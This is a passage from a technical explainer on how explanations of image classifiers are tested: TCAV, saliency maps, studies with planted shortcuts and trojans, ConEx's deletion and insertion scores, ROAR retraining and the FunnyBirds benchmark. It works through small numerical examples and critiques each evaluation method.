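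Kim and colleagues had noticed a related problem in an early version of their paper, where a lace-like texture got a high score for zebra. Almost any direction in a layer overlaps slightly with the direction that raises a class's logit. Suppose the logit rises by 1 for each unit of activation in the first channel and does not depend on the second. A concept vector of (0.1, 0.995) points almost entirely along the second channel, but moving one unit in that direction still raises the logit by 0.1 on every picture, so the TCAV score is 1.

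Kim and colleagues filtered out the lace-like texture with their test against random pictures, which catches an overlap that appears with only some sets of pictures. If the overlap appears with every set, the score will be consistently high and will pass the test. The random pictures can also make the scores unstable, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) warns that users may be unable to tell a real effect from sampling noise. In the captioned-image test, Kim and colleagues could check the scores against accuracy without captions, but someone using TCAV to find out what an ordinary network relies on usually has no such check.

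## Planted shortcuts: which explanations reveal a defect

An experimenter who plants a signal in the training data knows what the network relies on and can check explanations against it, which users of TCAV normally can't do. The experimenter can then test whether pixel-based and concept-based explanations lead people to the defect. The main argument for judging explanations by the defects they help people find is that the same test applies to both kinds, and that finding defects is a large part of why people want explanations. However, an explanation could reveal one planted defect and still misdescribe the rest of the network.

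In the captioned-image test, people chose between two cues that the researchers had named for them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a harder case. In their example, an engineer has to check a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by reading a hospital tag, but the engineer doesn't know that the tag matters. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, TCAV and a method that ranks training examples on networks with the same planted defects.

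### Making a defective network

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a signal in images of a single class, such as hands from before puberty, so that a network could recognise that class by the signal alone. The signal was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

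To find out whether a network had learned the signal, they took pictures without it that the network put in some other class. They added the signal and counted how many pictures switched:

```
spurious score = (pictures that switch to the signal's class) / (all pictures tested)
```

A network counted as defective if it had a score above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The scheme has no category for networks in between, which rely only partly on a signal.

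### Three measures and two scales

Adebayo and colleagues then compared explanations in three ways:

- **Known signal.** They compared the defective network's explanation of a picture containing the signal with an ideal explanation that credits only the signal. High similarity is good.
- **Cause for concern.** They compared the defective network's explanation of a picture without the signal with a normal network's explanation of the same picture. High similarity is bad, because someone who saw only such pictures would get no warning.
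- **False alarm.** They compared the two networks' explanations of a picture containing the signal. High similarity is bad, because the explanation would then point to the signal even in a network that ignores it.

For saliency maps, they measured similarity with SSIM, a score for how alike two images look, which reaches 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. SSIM cannot compare two lists of TCAV scores, so for those they used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test takes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

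```
D = max_t | F_1(t) − F_2(t) |
```

F₁(t) is the share of scores in the first list that are at most t, and F₂(t) is the same share for the second list. The test counts the lists as different if D is larger than chance would explain at the 5% level.

The three measures therefore have the same names for maps and concepts but don't form a common scale. A map can score 0.65 on the known-signal measure, while TCAV gets only a verdict of "different" or "not different", so the two results can't be ranked. A verdict of "not different" may also just mean there was too little data. If each list held six scores, for example, the gap would have to be at least 5/6 to be significant.

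### What the saliency maps showed

The table gives the SSIM scores for the hand X-rays. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
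| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag when it was in the picture, and did much the same for stripes, but did not mark the blurred background. Guided Backprop's maps were the closest to the ideal map for the tag, but they also looked the most alike between normal and defective networks.

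False alarms were a serious problem. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal network's maps with the ideal map for a defective network. For dog breeds with a tag, the normal network's gradient maps scored 0.76 and the defective network's scored 0.71, so by this measure the maps highlighted the tag slightly more in the network that ignored it. SSIM itself may be part of the cause. The ideal map is dark everywhere except on the tag, so any mostly dark map will resemble it to some degree.

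The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is only weak similarity, so the maps of the two networks did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. Their conclusion is plausible, because nobody could tell from a difference in the maps that a hospital tag is to blame, and an engineer with one network has no normal network to compare it with. But the scores alone don't establish it, because two normal networks trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, and the tables of results don't include that comparison.

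Saliency maps also cannot succeed on this measure, because the tag is absent, just as letters were missing in the letter-tag experiment. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives another example. A network learned to tell sheep from cows by a patch planted on the sheep pictures, and then often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not show the missing patch on those pictures, but a method that traced the prediction back to pixels in the training pictures showed it.

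### What TCAV and the training examples showed

For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues gave TCAV a concept for each planted signal and six anatomical concepts that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. TCAV revealed the network's reliance on the tag and the stripes when each was tested as a concept, but it did not reveal reliance on the blur. When they compared only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between defective and normal networks.

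They also report that TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps, because normal networks did not appear to rely on the planted signals. Their evidence includes a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that found no significant difference. They treat this similarity as a success for TCAV, although they had counted similarity on the same measure against the maps.

The third method uses influence functions, which estimate how much the error on a test picture would change if the network trained without a given training picture. When the test picture contained the planted signal, more of the top-ranked training pictures contained it too. A common quality score for such rankings is the share of top-ranked pictures that belong to the test picture's class. This score rose in the defective networks, so someone relying on it would have trusted them more. It presumably rose because all pictures with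 the signal belong to one class.

### The study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also compared all the formats on one scale in a user study. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or, as a control, only the network's predictions. One of the two groups received a warning about possible planted signals. The table shows the median ratings.

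| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Defective, no warning | Normal, warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues found that without the warning, no group clearly rejected the defective network. Among people who were warned, only those who saw TCAV scores did, and only when the signal was visible.

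On a milder reading of the medians, the warning may have made people who saw TCAV explanations more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the two networks apart. With either SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating was one point lower for the defective network than for the normal one, with or without the warning. For TCAV, the warning lowered both medians by a point, which put the defective network below the middle of the scale. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. The warned control group even rated the defective network above the normal one.

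People may also overlook a warning sign in a concept explanation. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether such an explanation suggested that the AI had included the background of a scene.

### Testing the method or the user's knowledge

Because TCAV tests only the concepts that a user supplies, the chance of finding a defect with it is a product:

```
P(found) = P(someone tests the signal) × P(TCAV reveals it, if tested)
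```

If TCAV reveals a tag 95% of the time when an engineer tests for it, but only one engineer in ten thinks of testing for tags, fewer than 10% of engineers will find the defect. The known-signal measure covers only how often TCAV reveals the tag once someone tests for it. The warning in the human study made users more likely to test for tags, so the warned TCAV group succeeded partly because of what the researchers had told them. Saliency maps also require some luck or knowledge, since the user has to look at a picture that contains the signal and explain the class that goes with it.

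ACE finds its own concepts from image segments, so it has little chance of presenting a planted signal as a concept if the signal never becomes a segment of its own. When Adebayo and colleagues checked whether segmentation algorithms would isolate the planted signals, the algorithms isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures tested and failed on the stripes and the blur.

### Rediscovering trojans

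Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, turned the search for planted defects into a benchmark. They used trojans, which are faults that make a network give a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. They planted 12 of these in a ResNet-50 by altering a small share of its training data:

- Four had a patch as the trigger. A smiley emoji pasted anywhere in the picture usually produced the label "bullfrog".
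- Four had a visual style as the trigger, such as the texture of elephant skin over the whole picture.
- Four had an ordinary object as the trigger. A picture that happened to contain a fork often came out as "cicada".

The test of 16 saliency methods assumed that the engineer already had pictures containing a patch. Each method's map was correlated with a mask that had 1 for every pixel in the patch and 0 elsewhere. The baseline was an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture without using the network.

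Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including plain gradients and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The other ten, including Integrated Gradients, did not.

This is a poor result for the maps, but correlation with the mask can give a correct map a low score. Each patch measured 64 × 64 pixels in a picture of 224 × 224. Suppose the network recognises the smiley by its eyes and mouth, which fill a tenth of the patch, and a map marks exactly those pixels. The map is correct, yet its correlation with the mask is only about 0.30. A map scores highest when it fills the whole square, whichever part of it the network uses.

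Casper and colleagues instead tested whether feature-synthesis tools helped people identify a trojan's trigger. These tools generate or search for pictures that push a network towards a given class, so they don't need a dataset that already contains the trigger. For each trojan, people looked at a tool's pictures and picked the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people saw each tool's pictures, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine tools together. People using the best single tool chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No tool helped people find the style triggers.

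The benchmark therefore also has two scales. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" than saliency maps, but a correlation with a mask can't be converted into a share of correct quiz answers. They could have tested the maps with the same quiz. The quiz's eight options also gave people a kind of prior knowledge, since recognising a fork on a list is easier than thinking of one. Casper and colleagues also warn that trojans tend to create unusually strong links between trigger and output, so planted defects may be easier to find than real ones.

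The 2023 benchmark included no concept vectors, but a later contest did. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a challenge to name four secret triggers in the same network. One entry, TextCAVs, is a version of TCAV that makes concept vectors from words instead of example pictures. Its developer had a language model list words similar to each ImageNet class. He then looked for concepts to which the trojaned network was more sensitive than a clean network, and correctly named all four triggers: spoon, carrot, chair and potted plant. Another entry, which generates trigger patches, also found all four.

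TextCAVs shows that a long list of words can partly replace a good guess about the trigger. It also relied on two advantages an engineer may lack: the triggers were common objects, which such a list is likely to contain, and a clean version of the network was available. Style triggers were still hard to find with every method in the contest.

### Newer concept methods

Research from 2026 has repeated the planted-shortcut design with other concept methods, and it casts doubt on TCAV's good record on false alarms. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) added a microscope-lens artifact to pictures of skin lesions, so that it was correlated with melanoma in some training sets. The study then tested a network trained without the artifact. As the correlation between artifact and melanoma in the test pictures increased, a linear probe, which measures how well a layer's activations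 predict a concept, gave the artifact up to 12% of the total importance. Scores from concept vectors also stayed high. The network had not changed, so the test pictures caused these false alarms.

Their own method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the class at once, and measures the share that none of them explains. It attributed less than 1% of the variation to the artifact in the last two layers of the clean network. In networks trained with the artifact on up to 90% of melanoma pictures, the artifact's share rose to 43%. ICON still needs a list of concepts. A large unexplained share can suggest that the list is missing something, but it could also mean that the layer encodes the listed concepts in a way that a linear method can't detect.

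In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether concept-based explanations can reveal a shortcut that is not among the listed concepts. They trained networks with coloured blocks on 0% to 100% of the pictures, using a different colour for each class. Their concepts covered only real features, such as parts of a face, so a good method should give these concepts less importance as the network relies more on the blocks. They measured this with a correlation, where 1 is ideal. On a dataset of faces and a dataset of everyday scenes, TCAV scored 0.27 and −0.42, neither significant. Their own method, which masks a concept and records the change in the class probability, scored 0.85 and 0.82.

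The comparison favours Tokas and colleagues' method, because TCAV counts only the direction of a concept's effect, so its score need not fall steadily as effects shrink. Their method is also hard to use in practice. They could see importance fall across 11 shortcut rates, but an engineer with one network sees only one level and cannot tell whether it is too low.

Other methods look for the shortcut directly. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, extract concepts by matrix factorisation, as CRAFT does, and then examine the network's mistakes. One of their datasets pairs waterbirds with water backgrounds in 95% of the training pictures. If the network misses a waterbird, the bird is in the picture but the water probably isn't. Vitry and colleagues nudge the activations towards the right answer and record which concepts switch on. For landbirds that the network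 wrongly calls waterbirds, they record which concepts switch off. The score for a concept is the average of the two net shares:

```
bias score = ½ × (share of misses where it switches on + share of false hits where it switches off)
```

A concept that switches on in 70% of the misses and off in 50% of the false hits scores 0.6. On the bird pictures, concepts scoring above 0.55 consisted mostly of background. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 17.9 percentage points, which is good evidence that the network had used them. The method did less well on a network that recognised blond hair partly by gender, where the concepts it picked out had a correlation of 0.163 with the known shortcut, compared with 0.124 for the rest.

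Methods of this type work only if the network makes mistakes. In one dataset in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), which also searches for unknown shortcuts, the validation pictures had the same correlations as the training pictures, and the network made at most five errors per class. An engineer whose test X-rays all came from the hospital with the tag would also see few errors. The paper set a target in advance, to confirm the true shortcut on at least four of five datasets with a precision of at least 0.5, and missed it under the strict rule for what counts as a match.

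Sparse autoencoders can also reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. *BlueGlass* (2025) describes one in an object detector, where a unit that responded strongly to hands was linked to the labels "knife" and "cell phone", even when neither object was visible. Because nobody planted this shortcut, the example can't show how many others the autoencoder missed or how often such units are misleading.

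A planted version would need a rule for deciding when a discovered concept counts as the shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) uses a simple rule for sounds. If a classifier does significantly better with the planted sound than without it, the method scores 1 if it produces a concept that matches the sound and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers could score saliency maps the same way by asking people to describe what the maps highlight and checking the descriptions against the planted signal. This would put both kinds of explanation on one scale, although the maps' score would depend partly on the people describing them.

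## ConEx: scoring concept explanations by deleting pixels

Asking people to describe what a map highlights is slow, and the answers vary from person to person. ConEx avoids this by turning a concept explanation into a heatmap, which a program can score with the deletion and insertion tests already used for saliency maps. Elisha and colleagues report that ConEx beat eight saliency methods on both tests. All nine heatmaps went through the same procedure, so their scores are comparable, but ConEx's scores only measure the parts of the concept explanation that its heatmap keeps.

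### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both scores in the paper that introduced RISE. The deletion score comes from these steps:

- Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
- Set the first few to zero, which makes them black, and record the class probability.
- Continue down the ranking until the whole picture is black.
- Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

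If the map ranks the right pixels first, the probability falls early and the area is small, so a low score is good. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels in the same order. The probability should rise early, so a high score is good.

```
deletion  = ∫ p(x with its top t removed) dt
insertion = ∫ p(blurred x with its top t restored) dt      (t from 0 to 1)
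```

In the zebra example, the correct map was 3, 4, 1, 0. Deletion therefore blanks the second patch, then the first, third and fourth. If we measure the logit instead of the probability, its values are 8, 4, 1, 0, 0, and the area under the curve is 2.25. Blanking the patches in the opposite order gives 8, 8, 7, 4, 0 and an area of 5.75.

Both scores depend only on how the map ranks the pixels. A map with the values 30, 4000, 2, 1 would also get 2.25, although those values are badly wrong.

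Petsiuk and colleagues restored pixels onto a blurred canvas but blacked them out for deletion. On a plain canvas, the classifier could label a restored oval region a balloon, whatever it contained. This happens less on a blurred canvas, which has fewer sharp edges. Blurring doesn't work well for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

### How ConEx builds its heatmap

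ConEx uses the language model GPT-4o to generate candidate attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. It keeps an attribute as a concept if a segmentation model finds that attribute in at least 15% of the class's pictures and the attribute passes a second threshold for how well the concepts cover the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

ConEx computes a concept vector by averaging the network's activations for segments that show the concept, then subtracting the average for segments that show other concepts. A segment on a black background would leave an artificial edge in the activations, so ConEx also passes the segment's outline through the network and keeps only activations from inside it.

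To find the concept in a new picture, ConEx weights each channel by its entry in the concept vector and adds the channels up in every grid cell:

```
M_k = min( 1, ReLU( Σ_h v_kh × A_h ) / n_k )
```

A_h is the activation of channel h, v_kh is the entry for channel h in the vector of concept k, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The constant n_k is the peak response to typical examples of the concept, so M_k runs from 0 to 1.

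This map shows where the network detects the concept, but not whether the concept affects the prediction. For that, ConEx uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a saliency method that starts with a class's score and passes it back through the layers, dividing it at each step among the units that produced it. If S_h is the relevance that reaches channel h, the concept's importance map is

```
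C_k = M_k × Σ_h ReLU(v_kh) × S_h
```

A cell gets a high value only if the concept is there and the channels associated with it contributed to the prediction.

Finally, ConEx gives each concept a weight. It zeroes the pixels where M_k is above its own average and measures the relative drop in the class probability p:

```
w_k = ( p(x) − p(x without k) ) / p(x)
heatmap = Σ_k w_k × C_k
```

If removing the yellow beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.2, the beak's map gets a weight of 0.75.

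The language model is unlikely to suggest a hospital tag as an attribute of a knee, and the coverage threshold favours parts of the object over its surroundings, so ConEx would probably miss the planted tags and backgrounds used in earlier experiments. Deletion can reveal this kind of omission, because if a map gives an important background low scores, the test removes that background too late.

### The results on ImageNet

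The table shows ResNet-50 scores, multiplied by 100, for ConEx and six of the eight saliency methods. Score-CAM is related to Grad-CAM.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.11 | 8.49 |
| IIA | 58.03 | 9.53 |
| Score-CAM | 56.92 | 11.97 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.81 | 12.74 |
| RISE | 53.96 | 13.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.12 | 11.54 |
| SHAP | 47.03 | 15.48 |

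ConEx also came first on both scores for two other networks and two other datasets, one of birds and one of dogs. Its lead over IIA on insertion ranged from 0.48 to 1.34 points across the nine combinations of network and dataset. The leads are consistent but small, and the tables include no error margins.

A one-point lead is also small compared with how much the scores vary between laboratories. Petsiuk and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and RISE on the same kind of network and the same dataset, and reported insertion scores of 67.66 for Grad-CAM and 72.67 for RISE. Both scores are much higher than those in the ConEx table, where Grad-CAM is ahead of RISE, so scores can't be compared across papers. The starting canvas may explain part of the difference, because Petsiuk and colleagues found that a blurred canvas raised every method's score.

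The settings of ConEx matter about as much as the choice of method. Elisha and colleagues tried other thresholds for the concept list, using five pictures per class. With stricter thresholds, insertion fell to 57.41 and deletion rose to 10.59, and looser ones gave 56.81 and 11.82. All four scores are worse than IIA's. The thresholds in the main experiment gave the best scores, while the saliency methods ran with their developers' recommended settings. If the researchers chose the thresholds by these scores, ConEx had an advantage that the other methods lacked.

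### Adding concepts to existing maps

ConEx differs from Grad-CAM in many ways, so its higher score doesn't show that concepts caused the improvement. Elisha and colleagues tested this more directly in one of their ablations, which are experiments that change one component at a time. They replaced LRP with three other saliency methods and compared each method alone with its ConEx version.

| Saliency method | Insertion, alone | Insertion, with concepts | Deletion, alone | Deletion, with concepts |
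|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.54 | 56.99 | 15.49 | 9.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 58.68 | 12.68 | 8.92 |
| IIA | 58.39 | 58.96 | 9.48 | 8.65 |

Every map improved, and the weakest improved most. Elisha and colleagues write that ConEx also improves significantly on LRP alone, but the table has no row for LRP alone.

Adding concepts changed several things at once, however. The concept maps limit the heatmap to regions that look like parts of the object and smooth out speckled maps such as SHAP's, and the weights add information about how the network responds to missing pixels. Any of these changes could raise the scores even if the concepts were wrong. A useful control, which none of the ablations includes, would keep the procedure but replace the concept vectors with random directions, or the named parts with unnamed patches of similar size.

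Another ablation replaced ConEx's concept vectors with those of other methods and left the rest unchanged. Insertion was 57.45 with ACE's vectors, 57.92 with ICE's and 56.98 with Visual-TCAV's, and deletion was between 9.58 and 10.61. All three combinations did worse than IIA without concepts. ConEx's advantage over the best saliency map therefore depends on how it makes its vectors, and doesn't come from using concepts as such.

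### Changing the units of an existing method

UnCLE, from *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026), keeps the algorithm of an existing method but changes the units it works with. LIME, for example, cuts a picture into superpixels, small patches of similar colour. It hides random sets of them, records the output each time, and fits a linear formula whose coefficients give each superpixel's importance. UnCLE gives LIME whole objects instead. It finds them with Segment Anything, a general segmentation model that *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues) had already used to supply concepts. To hide an object, UnCLE uses an image generator to paint background over it.

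Liu and colleagues measure the result with a relative of the deletion score, the average drop in probability:

```
AOPC = (1/100) × Σ_k [ p(x) − p(x without its top k% of units) ]      (k from 1 to 100)
```

The score is averaged over the test pictures, and higher is better. Across image, text and mixed tasks, the new units raised AOPC by 0.164 for LIME and by 0.151 for Kernel SHAP, a similar method. These gains are large, since the maximum AOPC is 1.

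But k is measured in units, and an object is usually bigger than a superpixel. In a picture with 50 equal-sized superpixels and five objects, the top 20% is either ten superpixels, which cover a fifth of the picture, or one object, which may cover half of it. Plotting the drop against the area removed would correct for this difference.

Liu and colleagues also compare UnCLE with the method of Sun and colleagues, which is fairer in this respect because both methods take their units from Segment Anything. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, AOPC was 0.349 for UnCLE's version of Kernel SHAP and 0.221 for the older method. That gap can't come from comparing objects with superpixels, but both are concept methods, so it doesn't show how either compares with saliency maps.

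### What the heatmap can't test

The deletion score doesn't depend on the concepts' names, as in the mislabelled beak example, and it depends little on their importances. In the zebra example, suppose the two concept vectors lie along the two channels, and each concept map is 1 where the concept is present and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by relevance then gives 3, 3, 0, 0 for stripes and 0, 1, 1, 0 for grass. The heatmap is 3, 4, 1, 0 if both concepts have equal weight, and 3, 5, 2, 0 if grass has twice the weight of stripes. The order of the patches is the same, so the deletion score stays at 2.25 even though the second explanation gives more weight to the wrong concept.

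Elisha and colleagues separately check whether concept vectors match their names by measuring each vector's cosine similarity to new segments that show the concept. For ResNet-50, the average similarity was 0.68 for ConEx and 0.56 for the next best method. This is useful evidence that a vector called "yellow beak" responds to yellow beaks. However, the researchers encoded the test segments with ConEx's own masking procedure, which favours vectors made in the same way. The measure also has no counterpart for saliency maps, so it can't help compare them with concept explanations.

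The scores also favor maps that cover everything. A correct map of grass alone would be 0, 1, 1, 0. Deleting patches in its order removes the second and third before the first, so its deletion score is 2.75 at best, worse than the full map's 2.25. This is why Elisha and colleagues left out Visual-TCAV's single-concept maps. As a substitute, they tested a version of ConEx with Visual-TCAV's vectors, but this tests the vectors and not the explanations a user of Visual-TCAV would see.

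Another problem is that ConEx gets its weights the same way the deletion test scores explanations, by blacking out pixels and recording the class probability. In effect, it measures part of its own score in advance. RISE has a similar advantage because it also works by covering pixels. This approach is reasonable if faithfulness means predicting what happens when pixels disappear, but it makes a good deletion score weaker evidence that the explanation is right in any other sense. Elisha and colleagues don't report how ConEx does with all its weights set to 1.

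*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) adds the insertion and deletion scores to the training objective and obtains explanations that score better. After such training, a high score mainly shows that the training worked.

### Deleting whole concepts

The deletion test can check concept importances if it removes one concept at a time instead of following a merged heatmap. Ghorbani and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced ACE. They cut 1,000 ImageNet pictures into segments, assigned each segment to the most similar concept, and removed or added concepts in order of their TCAV scores. Removing the top five concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Starting from nothing and adding the top five restored about 80% of the original accuracy. To test whether the ranking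 matters, they also removed concepts in random and reverse order.

ConEx's version of the test takes importances for individual pictures from a method called MCD, where it can. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, let a concept consist of several directions in a layer instead of one. They split the averaged activations φ into one part per concept and a remainder, and multiply each part by the class weights w:

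```
φ · w = φ_1 · w + φ_2 · w + … + φ_rest · w
```

Each term is a concept's importance, and as with ICE, the terms plus a constant add up to the logit. This calculation doesn't remove any pixels, so a deletion test gives independent evidence about its result, which it can't do for ConEx's weights. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) builds on MCD and uses concept deletion and insertion to check its importances.

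For ResNet-50, Elisha and colleagues report these scores on 1,000 pictures from 100 classes:

| Method | Concept insertion | Concept deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 51.20 | 8.74 |
| MCD | 48.16 | 9.56 |
| ACE | 44.89 | 10.82 |
| ICE | 43.74 | 11.28 |

No saliency method appears in this table, because a map has no concepts to remove.

This test does detect an incorrect ranking of the concepts. In the zebra picture, removing stripes and then grass takes the logit from 8 to 1 to 0, an area of 2.5. Removing grass first takes it from 8 to 3 to 0, an area of 3.5.

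The drops are too large, though. Deleting the stripes region blanks the first two patches and lowers the logit by 7, but stripes contribute only 6. Deleting the grass region blanks the second and third patches and lowers the logit by 5, but grass contributes only 2. The second patch contains both concepts, so deleting either region also removes part of the other concept. As a result, the two drops add up to 12, although the logit was only 8.

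Overlap can even make a concept that the network ignores look important. Suppose the network also has a channel for hooves, with a weight of zero, and the hooves are in the first two patches. Deleting those patches lowers the logit by 7, the same as deleting the stripes, so an explanation that named hooves as the main reason would pass the test. ConEx's heatmap is partly protected from this error, because the hooves channel has no relevance and its map would be blank.

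Removing stripes from the activations would leave the grass unchanged and give the correct drops of 6 and 2. An image generator could do the same in the picture by repainting the animal without stripes, but only if it changed nothing else. Liu and colleagues show an example in which UnCLE edits attributes such as colour or texture and leaves the object in place, but they give no deletion scores for it.

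Concept-by-concept deletion is also the only pixel test that can be run with ConEx on vision transformers. These networks cut a picture into square patches and mix information from all of them at every layer. After a few layers, the activations for a patch no longer describe only that part of the picture, and a beak smaller than a patch, or split between two, is hard to locate. ConEx therefore produces importances for whole classes but no heatmaps for these networks. On the transformer ViT-B, it scored 35.33 on concept insertion, ahead of MCD's 33.23 but far below its own 51.20 on ResNet-50. The comparison with saliency maps covers only convolutional networks.

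### Pictures unlike any in training

All these tests assume that the probability falls because the network has lost evidence. The off-distribution objection is that it may instead fall because a photograph with black holes in it looks unlike anything in the network's training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the problem can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on pictures altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the object was still in the picture, so most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on such pictures.

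The shape of the holes probably matters as well. Integrated Gradients came third of nine on deletion in the ConEx experiments but eighth on insertion. Its maps are speckled, so deletion scatters black dots over the picture, which may confuse the network quickly wherever the dots fall. Compact regions seem to do less harm. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank canvas, and for 20 of their 100 classes, the network still recognised more than 80% of these pictures. If shape has this effect, the tests score speckled saliency maps and ConEx's smooth heatmaps differently for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

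The simplest reply is to vary what replaces the deleted pixels. Elisha and colleagues repeated their tests with black, two kinds of random noise, blur, and patches from other pictures. ConEx stayed ahead, and the differences between methods changed by less than 2%, so black in particular probably did not cause the result. However, most of these replacements still look unnatural, and a change of nearly 2% could be as large as ConEx's lead over IIA.

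Inpainting, which UnCLE uses, fills the deleted region with something plausible. Liu and colleagues ran an object detector on the generated pictures and found that 98.1% met the request, such as removing an object. The detector doesn't check whether the generator changed anything else or added new evidence. If the generator replaces a zebra with grass, the probability of "zebra" may fall because the zebra is gone or because there is more grass. Inpainting is also slower. With it, LIME takes about 12 seconds per explanation instead of 2.

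Hooker and colleagues' own reply is to retrain. Their procedure, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has three steps:

- Compute a map for every picture in the training and test sets.
- Replace the top-ranked share of each picture's pixels with the average colour.
- Train new networks from scratch on the damaged pictures and measure their accuracy.

If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the map's top-ranked pixels were informative. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking on an artificial dataset with 16 features, of which four were informative. This ranking put the uninformative features first, so they were removed first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

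On ImageNet and two other datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random rankings. Only two methods that combine many noisy gradients, by squaring them before averaging or by taking their variance, did clearly better. The experiment trained five new networks on each of 540 modified datasets. Running ROAR on ConEx would require explaining every training image first. Elisha and colleagues did not retrain.

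Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the map explains, and that redundant features can hide an important one. This seriously limits ROAR as a test of faithfulness. For example, a network might recognise young hands by a hospital tag, and a map might correctly mark the tag. Once the tag is deleted, a new network can learn to use the bones instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall, so ROAR would give a correct map a poor score. A new network can also learn from the shape of the deleted region. If a map marks the whole bird, the outline of the missing pixels may still reveal the species.

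Elisha and colleagues say they also tested ConEx on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds, because photographs with deleted pixels are unfamiliar to the network. In a drawn picture, an experimenter can leave out a beak without making a hole, and the result is familiar if the network was also trained on incomplete birds.

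## FunnyBirds: converting every explanation into part importances

Hesse and colleagues designed FunnyBirds so that they could remove part of an object and still have an image like those the network was trained on. Each bird has a plain body and five parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Redrawing a bird without one part shows how much the network relied on that part, and explanations can be checked against this result. To compare explanations in different formats, Hesse and colleagues convert each one into importance scores for the same five parts.

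### Birds with missing parts

Hesse and colleagues designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 6 wings, 4 feet and 9 tails, which differ in shape, colour or both. These make 2,592 possible birds, from which they drew 50 at random as the species. The training set has 50,000 pictures and the test set 500, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert named 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

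FunnyBirds removes between zero and five parts at random from the birds in half of its training pictures. An incomplete bird may fit several species, so the network is trained to give equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts. If a bird without its tail could belong to either of two species, the right answer is 50% for each. Because the network has seen birds with missing parts during training, removing a part to test an explanation avoids the off-distribution objection to blacked-out pixels. Hooker and colleagues had to train new networks after deleting pixels, but FunnyBirds can test an explanation on the same network it explains.

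The reference importance of a part is the drop in the species' logit when the part is missing:

```
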